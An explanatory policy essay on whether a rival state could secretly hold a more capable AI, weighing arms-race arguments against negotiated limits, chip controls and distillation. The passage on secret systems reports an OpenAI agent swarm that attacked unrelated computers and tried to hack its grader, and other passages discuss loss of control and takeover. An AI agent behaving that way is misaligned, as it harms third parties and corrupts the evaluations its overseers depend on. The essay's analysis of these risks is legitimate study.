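# Could a rival state secretly hold a much more capable AI, and what should national policy do about it?

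## What the scenario says and what it assumes

Governments learn most of what they know about each other's artificial intelligence from released models. The worry is that a rival state might build an AI system well ahead of any its competitors know of, share it with no one, and use it to work on new materials, chemistry, warfare or the control of its own population. In the usual version, the United States worries that China has such a system.

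This worry affects whether a country that leads in AI can safely slow down. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He holds that democracies can pace only as far as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She writes that published tests have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still wonder whether China has a secret advantage that the tests miss. No measured lead is large enough to remove that doubt, because the tests cover only what the rival has shown.

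### Four claims, and a fifth

The scenario bundles together four claims:

1. A rival can build a system much more capable than the best one its competitors know of.
2. It can hide that system, or at least hide how good it is.
3. It would choose to withhold the system, using it while giving outsiders no access, when it could have sold it, published it or shown it off.
4. The hidden system would give it real power over other states.

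The four claims need different kinds of evidence. Whether a state could build the AI is a question of engineering, whether it could hide it is a question for intelligence work, and whether it would withhold it depends on its incentives. Whether the AI would give it power depends on the slow process of turning AI into weapons or factories. All four claims must be true, so someone who gives each one even odds, granted the ones before it, should give the whole scenario a one in sixteen chance. Governments spend heavily against less likely disasters, so the scenario still deserves attention, but people sometimes invoke it with far more confidence than those odds justify. Some of the claims also make others less likely. A bigger training effort makes a breakthrough more likely but harder to conceal, and a state that fields strange new weapons gives its rivals evidence of its AI.

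The claim about power has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the system gives its owner an edge in some fields. In the strong form, it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the strong form caught on in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. It was accompanied by the beliefs that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks) was imminent and that it would arrive suddenly. The think tank CNAS is more cautious. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail.

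Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion "so we must race" requires a fifth, that racing is the best response. A person can believe in the hidden Chinese system and still think that a faster American programme would do nothing to find it, would provoke China into hurrying, or would produce an American system that nobody can control. The fifth claim can also be true when the others are false, since a government might have good reasons to race against a rival whose abilities are fully public.

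An exercise at the research organisation RAND shows how much depends on the fifth claim. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which participants advised an imaginary president. In the game, American intelligence had reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had reached AGI itself and asked for government support. Given the same scenario, participants who cared most about falling behind China wanted to hamper the Chinese programme or speed up the American one, while those who cared most about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. A role-playing game cannot settle which group was right, but it suggests that the intelligence report alone did not decide the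 policy.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It is a very large network of simple calculating units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. Developers first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with more selective examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they connect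 the model to tools such as a web browser and put it into use.

AI progress comes from data, compute (the processing power that chips supply) and algorithmic insights (methods that get more capability out of the same compute). Compute is harder to hide than insights because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, while an insight may fit on a few pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that training methods have become two to six times more efficient each year. If the figure is three, a result that took 90,000 chips last year takes 30,000 of the same chips this year, over the same training time. A state with secret insights could therefore get the same result with less of the equipment that makes a project hard to hide. But if those insights leaked, a rival with more chips would gain more from them.

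Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model, which makes theft a tempting shortcut. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that a thief who steals only released models remains a follower. To reach the frontier, a state would have to steal the weights of a model still in internal use.

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them. A company can publish one model and still withhold a better one.

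In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. This does not require the teacher's weights, and it costs a small fraction of what it would to develop the same abilities from scratch. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, and that Beijing rejected the charge and called the practice common in the industry. The important limit for the hidden-system scenario is that distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it can bring a follower close to the frontier but not, by itself, past it. Distillation also gives the leader a motive for secrecy, since rivals cannot query a model they cannot access.

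*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. Part of the delay before release is routine, because a new model needs weeks of further tuning, safety work and cost-cutting before customers can use it. Stix and colleagues expected competitive advantage to become the stronger reason for delay. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its owner may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling access to competitors.

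That loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. It has begun, at least for programming. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per person as they had on average before 2025, and AI wrote more than 80% of it, according to company figures cited in America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, so the figures do not show that models are improving eight times faster. Still, the loop is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to widen, and it runs on models that outsiders never see.

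### Three ways to be hidden

People say "secret AI" about three quite different situations, and evidence for one often turns up as evidence for another.

The most ordinary case is a known project whose best model is unreleased. In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Outsiders knew who had built Model 2 and roughly what it was for, but could not use it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. News of them sometimes gets out early. Fortune (2026), for example, learned of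 Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, through a data leak.

In a different case, outsiders know about a project but underestimate its abilities. The owner might cause this deliberately. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state afraid of sabotage would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress, though this remains a conjecture. The available example involved no deception. Observers knew about the Chinese company DeepSeek but misjudged what it could do. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American counterparts, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

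A covert project is an AI development effort whose existence is hidden from other states. There is no publicly documented example in AI, so the usual illustration is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The $200 billion programme in the RAND game is close to a covert project, but in the game American intelligence has already discovered it.

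The boundaries between these cases are not perfectly sharp. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, is publicly known but has never released a model, and hardly anyone outside it knows what it has. The America First Policy Institute says that the American government has no view into its work. The distinction still matters because the cases are often confused. Model 2 is good evidence that developers withhold strong systems, but it is no evidence that a state could conceal the data centres and staff behind one. The remedies also differ. A disclosure law can cover an unreleased model at a domestic company, and better testing can correct a misjudgement like the one about R1, but neither would reveal a covert project abroad.

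### The position in December 2026, seen from both capitals

The strongest public models are American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind, and the Tom's Hardware article says Chinese models generally may be as many as nine months behind. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, relaying an investigation by Axios, describes unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI that go significantly beyond the public ones. One of them, a version of Claude, was behind the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis,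 a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The capability lead, meaning how far one side's best system is ahead of the other's, is therefore known only for released models. The gap could be larger or smaller once unreleased systems are counted.

Seen from Beijing, this is the scenario with the roles reversed. American companies are withholding AI that is more capable than anything China can obtain and that may well confer power. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that Chinese officials fear Mythos, which Anthropic keeps to selected users, could serve as an offensive weapon, and that they ask why the company denies China access for normal purposes. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has said that China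 needs its own Mythos. A Chinese analyst could also find signs of a coming American state project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

In the summer of 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). It was unclear whether any limits would follow. If they do, Washington will see less of what Chinese companies can do and will have more reason to suspect the worst, although Beijing sees the step as protection against theft and foreign pressure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma,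 in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response.

The symmetry is limited because the American secrets belong to companies, and the American government does not know all of them either. The America First Policy Institute complains that the testing arrangements set up in June 2026 are voluntary and cover only models that developers plan to release, not those they plan to keep to themselves. The institute overstates this when it calls undisclosed models "entirely unknown" to Washington, since officials could read about Model 2 in Anthropic's risk report two months later. But the report told them only what Anthropic chose to disclose, and the government might still have to ask companies how capable the best American system is.

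## The case for racing to keep a lead

Someone who wants the United States to race does not have to believe that China has a hidden system. It is enough that China could have one, that nobody in Washington can rule it out, and that the cost of being wrong might be permanent. The argument then runs in four steps:

1. Advanced AI may give whoever gets it first a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Nobody can see whether a rival is holding back, so a promise to hold back is worth little.
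3. A lead protects its holder whether or not the rival is honest.
4. A government should therefore build faster, guard its laboratories against theft and keep advanced chips away from the rival.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. The essays are about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists. He imagines billions of automated researchers working day and night and making a century of military progress in under ten years.

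Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what such a lead would mean in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improve themselves quickly enough. He thinks it could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. But the comparison leaves out a step, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its troops, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in designing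 things.

His case against arms control includes the risk of a hidden rival. The treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. A limit on AI would lack that safety margin. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a government that signs a treaty and then secretly starts a crash programme could overtake all the others. Fear of such a programme is enough to make each side race, so the treaty can fail even if nobody starts one.

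Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety. In his view, a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems and still be in front, while a country only two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. Once an American victory was clear, he would have Washington offer China a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the technology.

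His warning against counting China out has held up well. When he gave it, Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American companies, and they are now months behind the frontier. He also predicted, in the security section of *Situational Awareness*, that key American breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and the public evidence points mostly to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation rather than leaks. But a successful theft might stay secret, so the prediction could still turn out to be right.

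Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories that kept their secrets to be years ahead. In the summer of 2026, on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, estimated the lead at six to nine months. Sasha Baker, who has the same job at OpenAI, guessed about six months. Both estimates are closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years.

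### The Commission, Anthropic and the White House

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially backed the argument in 2024, when it listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its recommendations to Congress. Despite the name, *U.S. Commission proposes Manhattan Project-style strategy for AGI to compete against China* describes multiyear government contracts for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies rather than a secret laboratory.

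The Commission has since put more weight on denial and on data. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a single economic agency to counter China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) names AI, chips and data security as its main themes. In August, the Commission's vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, had called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The Commission was concerned that China systematically collects factory and business data that web crawlers can't reach. For the same reason, its research staff had concluded in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) that even successful controls on training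 compute might not stop China from building AI advantages out of its manufacturing economy.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the case in more detail by describing two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the US government has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. An American model released that year with a jump in ability like Mythos's would have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US government has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI into its economy and armed forces faster.

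Anthropic also comes closest to the hidden-rival scenario when it discusses Mythos. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, it argues, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have used it to attack American infrastructure. The company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they go best when the American lead is large. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones it wants to hold back, so its figures deserve checking, but its reasoning should be judged on its merits.

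Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that Donald Trump and Joe Biden both believe America must keep its lead or face a world dominated by communist China. At a White House meeting with technology executives in September 2026, Trump said that whoever wins at superintelligence, or "SI", wins any competition, as Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice* reports. He added that America was ahead and that he would never stifle the technology. He prefers self-regulation to government rules and wants unfettered development to outpace China, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). A few days after the meeting, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

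The US position leaves some room for agreement with China. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

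Anthropic and the White House therefore want the same lead for different purposes. Anthropic wants time for safety work, and its chief executive has proposed using part of the lead to slow down, while the president wants to stay ahead.

### Denying chips

Chip controls are the best answer that advocates of racing have to a hidden project. A secret training run needs chips just as a public one does, so a shortage can slow it even if Washington hasn't found it. Chhabra says in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that a rival who steals the methods still needs the hardware to use them.

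A secret algorithmic insight could let a rival manage with less compute. Anthropic replies that finding such insights takes many compute-intensive experiments, so the side with more chips should also find more insights. This is plausible on average, but a rival could still make a lucky discovery. Its government could also give a hidden project priority access to the country's chips, in which case a national shortage would hurt ordinary companies well before it hurt the project Washington fears most.

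Washington has not applied the policy consistently. The first Trump administration restricted chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration extended the restrictions to more equipment and to advanced chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules, and officials now review certain chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them.

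Renting was the larger gap, because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Commerce Department addressed this on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule that took effect three days later. The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

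Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to linked data centres taken together, to access through an intermediary, and to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Exporters must also keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers.

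Those provisions matter because a covert project would presumably rent under a false name. A state that wanted 30,000 chips without a licence would need about forty separate arrangements of 750, each with a convincing owner. If it linked the sites to train one model, they would count as a single arrangement. Still, the rule depends on paperwork that a determined intelligence service could forge. It is also not a ban, because officials will decide licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

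A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records with a foreign operator. If the rule drives that work back to China, the company will have fewer chips, but Washington may know less about what it does with them. Advocates of racing seldom discuss this trade-off.

The evidence that denying China computing power works rests on judgments about what would have happened otherwise. The Commission's 2026 report credits export restrictions with most of the gap in computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), and Chhabra thinks it very possible that China would lead without them. The House Select Committee on China says that America and its allies hold the key chokepoints but complains of gaps in policy and enforcement. It is uncertain whether those gaps will close. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes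 American controls as caught between deal-making with Beijing and robust enforcement.

### Stopping distillation and theft

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, a practice known as distillation. Chinese developers gathered the models' outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, according to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committee wants to penalize distillation. Anthropic asks Congress to make clear that it is illegal and wants companies to share information about attacks. Chhabra estimates that without distillation the American lead would be about 18 months.

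These measures would do almost nothing against a hidden system that is already ahead, because its owner has no stronger model to copy. They can keep a covert project that is still behind from copying a stronger model, so that it takes longer to catch up and pull ahead.

Tighter security addresses the threat of a secret rival more directly. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself. A rival that had been far behind could run the stolen model in secret, use it to build a better one, and erase the American lead without the usual signs of a long training effort. He also thinks that American labs' algorithmic secrets could help China as much as multiplying its compute by ten or more, and that an insider could pass on the essentials in an hour-long call.

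He proposes data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers in secure rooms, strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and attack tests by the National Security Agency. Companies could start on this alone, but he believes they could keep out a determined state only with government help. He answers the complaint that this slows research by arguing that a country that keeps 90% of its speed and all of its secrets is better off than one that runs at full speed and gives everything away. The argument is good even if there is no hidden rival. Locked laboratories also threaten China less than a crash programme does, although they make American work harder for Beijing to see.

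### State-backed projects

Protection on that scale leads naturally to a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* sets out a detailed plan for one, from securing hardware and energy supplies to the chain of command, on the grounds that private laboratories are exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage. Trump has moved some way in this direction by putting Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* likens to the Manhattan Project.

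A state project would counter a rival's secret AI by making sure that America has one at least as capable. It could pool chips that companies now hold separately and use the strongest models for defense before any release. But it would look alarming to other countries.

### When the answer is also a threat

If Washington starts a secret programme because Beijing might have one, Beijing will have a stronger reason to start its own than Washington had. The Chinese commentator Mei Yang, in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026), already reads the September measures as turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Suspicion can also reduce what each side knows. In July 2026, for example, Kuiken led the Commission's first delegation to China in seven years and could not get many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by 观察者网, explains that Beijing regards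 the Commission as a participant in policy and sees a risk in letting executives speak to it frankly.

An even graver danger, according to Aschenbrenner, is that rivals will have a strong incentive to disable the leading side's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent. A visible lead could therefore provoke an attack.

Supporters of racing reply that China will compete even if America does not provoke it. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its major chip programmes years before the American export controls, and Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to mobilise as soon as AI's power becomes obvious, whatever Washington does. Supporters also argue that American restraint would not reassure Chinese leaders, because they could not verify it. They consider a close race the most dangerous kind, so they would rather get well ahead and negotiate from that lead.

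China did want its own chips anyway, so the first part of this reply is sound. But a long-standing chip policy is weak evidence that China would start a covert crash programme whatever the United States did, and American conduct could still affect how fast and how secretly China works.

Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength is to make China an offer once it is clear that America will win, but that can never be entirely clear while a rival might secretly be ahead. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could by then overpower it, although the case for racing began with the claim that such promises are worth little. Aschenbrenner thinks China would negotiate because it had no other option, but he also says the deal is meant to prevent a last-ditch attack, which a cornered government might choose instead.

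## The case for negotiated limits

The same fear of a hidden rival leads other people to want an agreement with China. They argue that if AI could let one country overpower the rest, the countries that are behind will be tempted to attack the leader, and the leader will be tempted to cut corners on safety. Whoever controls the winning system could also overpower their fellow citizens. Winning would therefore be so dangerous that both sides would do better to hold back.

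### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this argument in detail in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, without defending them, two assumptions that the case for racing needs: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They then argue that, under those assumptions, racing would be extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

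Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, because a rival that could still retaliate could not be forced to submit. China or Russia would therefore see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence. Either might risk a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

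Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to escape this danger. China might fail to notice what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but they think this is unlikely to work because a rival could watch its energy use, construction and researchers. Or China might expect to win and see no need to attack, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the spare months that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. Better security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing the work.

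If the United States built an AI that could defeat the armed forces of every other great power, that AI could also defeat American forces, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing the race. A decisive lead would also make losing control more likely. Rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, so such a lead probably requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave the least time to develop new ways to control the AI.

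Even a system that obeys its owner would put enormous power in the hands of one company, one project leader or one part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier. A race would produce this power quickly, in secret and with little public oversight, even though advocates of racing want to protect liberal democracy from a Chinese victory.

Even so, states may not hold back. Katzke and Futerman imagine that Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't, with results that Washington considers equally bad. On these figures Washington will build, and it would stop only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Rumours of a hidden Chinese system raise that estimate, and an agreement that Washington trusts would lower it.

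They call this situation a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so no promise to hold back is credible. Their illustration gives the following payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
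| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification, the methods each side uses to check that the other is keeping an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

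### Where a racer can resist

The payoffs are invented, and someone who favours racing can reasonably invent others. If racing alone against a rival that holds back is worth 9 instead of 2, Washington needs to be 50% sure of Chinese restraint. If it is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who favours racing can also leave that payoff at 2 and argue that being overpowered is much worse than an ordinary arms race. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to about 58%. Katzke and Futerman would find it hard to reject that change, because they treat being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case.

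Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a more general model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Aditya Sinha summarises in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. It has two players and four variables: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on the values of these variables, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being cheated (Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma), or the player ahead pauses while the one behind sprints to overtake it. The larger the prize for the winner, the fewer the cases in which any agreement is rational. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins describes the largest prize possible, and a leader who believes it will race even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers.

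Advocates of racing who want only a general American lead in technology can avoid the argument, since Katzke and Futerman agree that such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence. But these advocates then have to give up the claim that a few months' lead could become permanent, which was the main reason to fear a hidden rival so much.

The prediction of war is the least supported part of the argument. American leaders have talked openly about winning the race to superintelligence, and Beijing has publicly responded with complaints and talks. If Katzke and Futerman are right about how states reason, the Chinese leadership must either doubt that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage or think it can still catch up. It might change its mind late in a race, when an attack would be most tempting.

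They answer the hidden-rival scenario mostly by arguing that such a project could not stay hidden. If they are right, Washington has less to fear and a treaty is easier to check. They concede in a note that developers might learn to spread training over many sites, or to train with much less equipment, which would make control harder. Washington would then have more reason to fear a hidden rival, and a treaty would be less reliable. Much of the disagreement between racers and negotiators therefore depends on how well a large project can be hidden.

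### Is a secret system less safe for its owner?

A state that keeps its AI secret also hides it from most of the people who could find out what is wrong with it. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of their own for the good of the group, and tried to hack into the program that graded them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation, so other developers could learn from the failure. If the same thing happened inside a covert project, only the people already cleared to work there could notice it, and they would have nobody outside to ask for help.

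*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the United States and China to publish what goes on in the data centres that train frontier models, including the training methods and the techniques for keeping models under control. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. He expects openness to speed up safety research. It would also make a secret lead harder to build, though each country would have to reveal methods it now tries to keep from the other.

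Secrecy does not remove every check. A secret project can examine its own dangers, as physicists on the Manhattan Project did when they discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. A covert AI project could also read everything that open laboratories publish about safety, while publishing nothing itself. Open laboratories also limit what outsiders can see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that AI companies have given outside evaluators some access, but not the full access they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

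A state that hides an AI system, and so cannot get a second opinion on it, is more likely to miss a serious fault. This risk will discourage a rival from hiding a system only if the rival's leaders believe it exists. A hidden system could also cause a disaster that its owner never intended, which gives other states a reason to share warnings about safety failures even with a competitor.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

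Amodei is an unexpected ally for supporters of negotiated limits. Katzke and Futerman quote him as an advocate of a race, because in 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he still wants a lead but proposes using it to develop AI more slowly. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry and because the OpenAI swarm had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

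He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. In his view a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
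2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since competition law may forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes several levels of the last step. Governments could start by banning certain dangerous uses, such as AI-assisted work on biological weapons. They could then test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body and perhaps limit how fast AI improves itself. A general slowdown would be much harder to agree on, because a country that cheated could gain so much. Amodei's rule is that an agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that a cheater would not gain an overwhelming military advantage.

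That rule makes sense if a rival may have a hidden system. A ban on AI-designed pathogens is worth having even if China is secretly ahead, because China could get ahead with or without it. A speed limit on self-improvement is much riskier to sign. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas nobody can see a rate of self-improvement from outside.

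Amodei would never let the slowdown among democracies use up more than the existing lead, so it does not depend on Chinese promises. But Washington would need to know how large the lead is. Suppose American models are six months ahead of the best ones China has shown, and a hidden Chinese system is four months ahead of those. Washington could then slow down by only two months before falling behind, but it would think it could slow down by six. Qian doubts that any measured lead would be large enough to reassure people in Washington.

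ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to think that slowing down would reduce the American lead less than it seems. It estimates that Chinese companies are now about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Besides distilling American models, they save effort by using methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on the compute or automation that American companies use would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that a domestic slowdown would slow China.

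Lighter measures would set the United States back even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates were asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with an American compute advantage of about ten to one.

These estimates apply to rivals that are following the United States. A covert project that had already passed the American frontier would have no one to follow, so an American slowdown would not slow it. Holding models back also has a drawback in Beijing, because China would face more powerful American systems that it cannot see.

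Amodei asks the United States to slow down and also to widen its lead over China by restricting chips and stopping distillation, a combination that looks rather different from the Chinese side. Sinha compares this to the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the player behind sprints. In the model, the player behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a chip shortage does not make it stop. Sinha complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. His criticism of the balance is fair, but a chip shortage can still slow the sprint, which is all Amodei needs from it.

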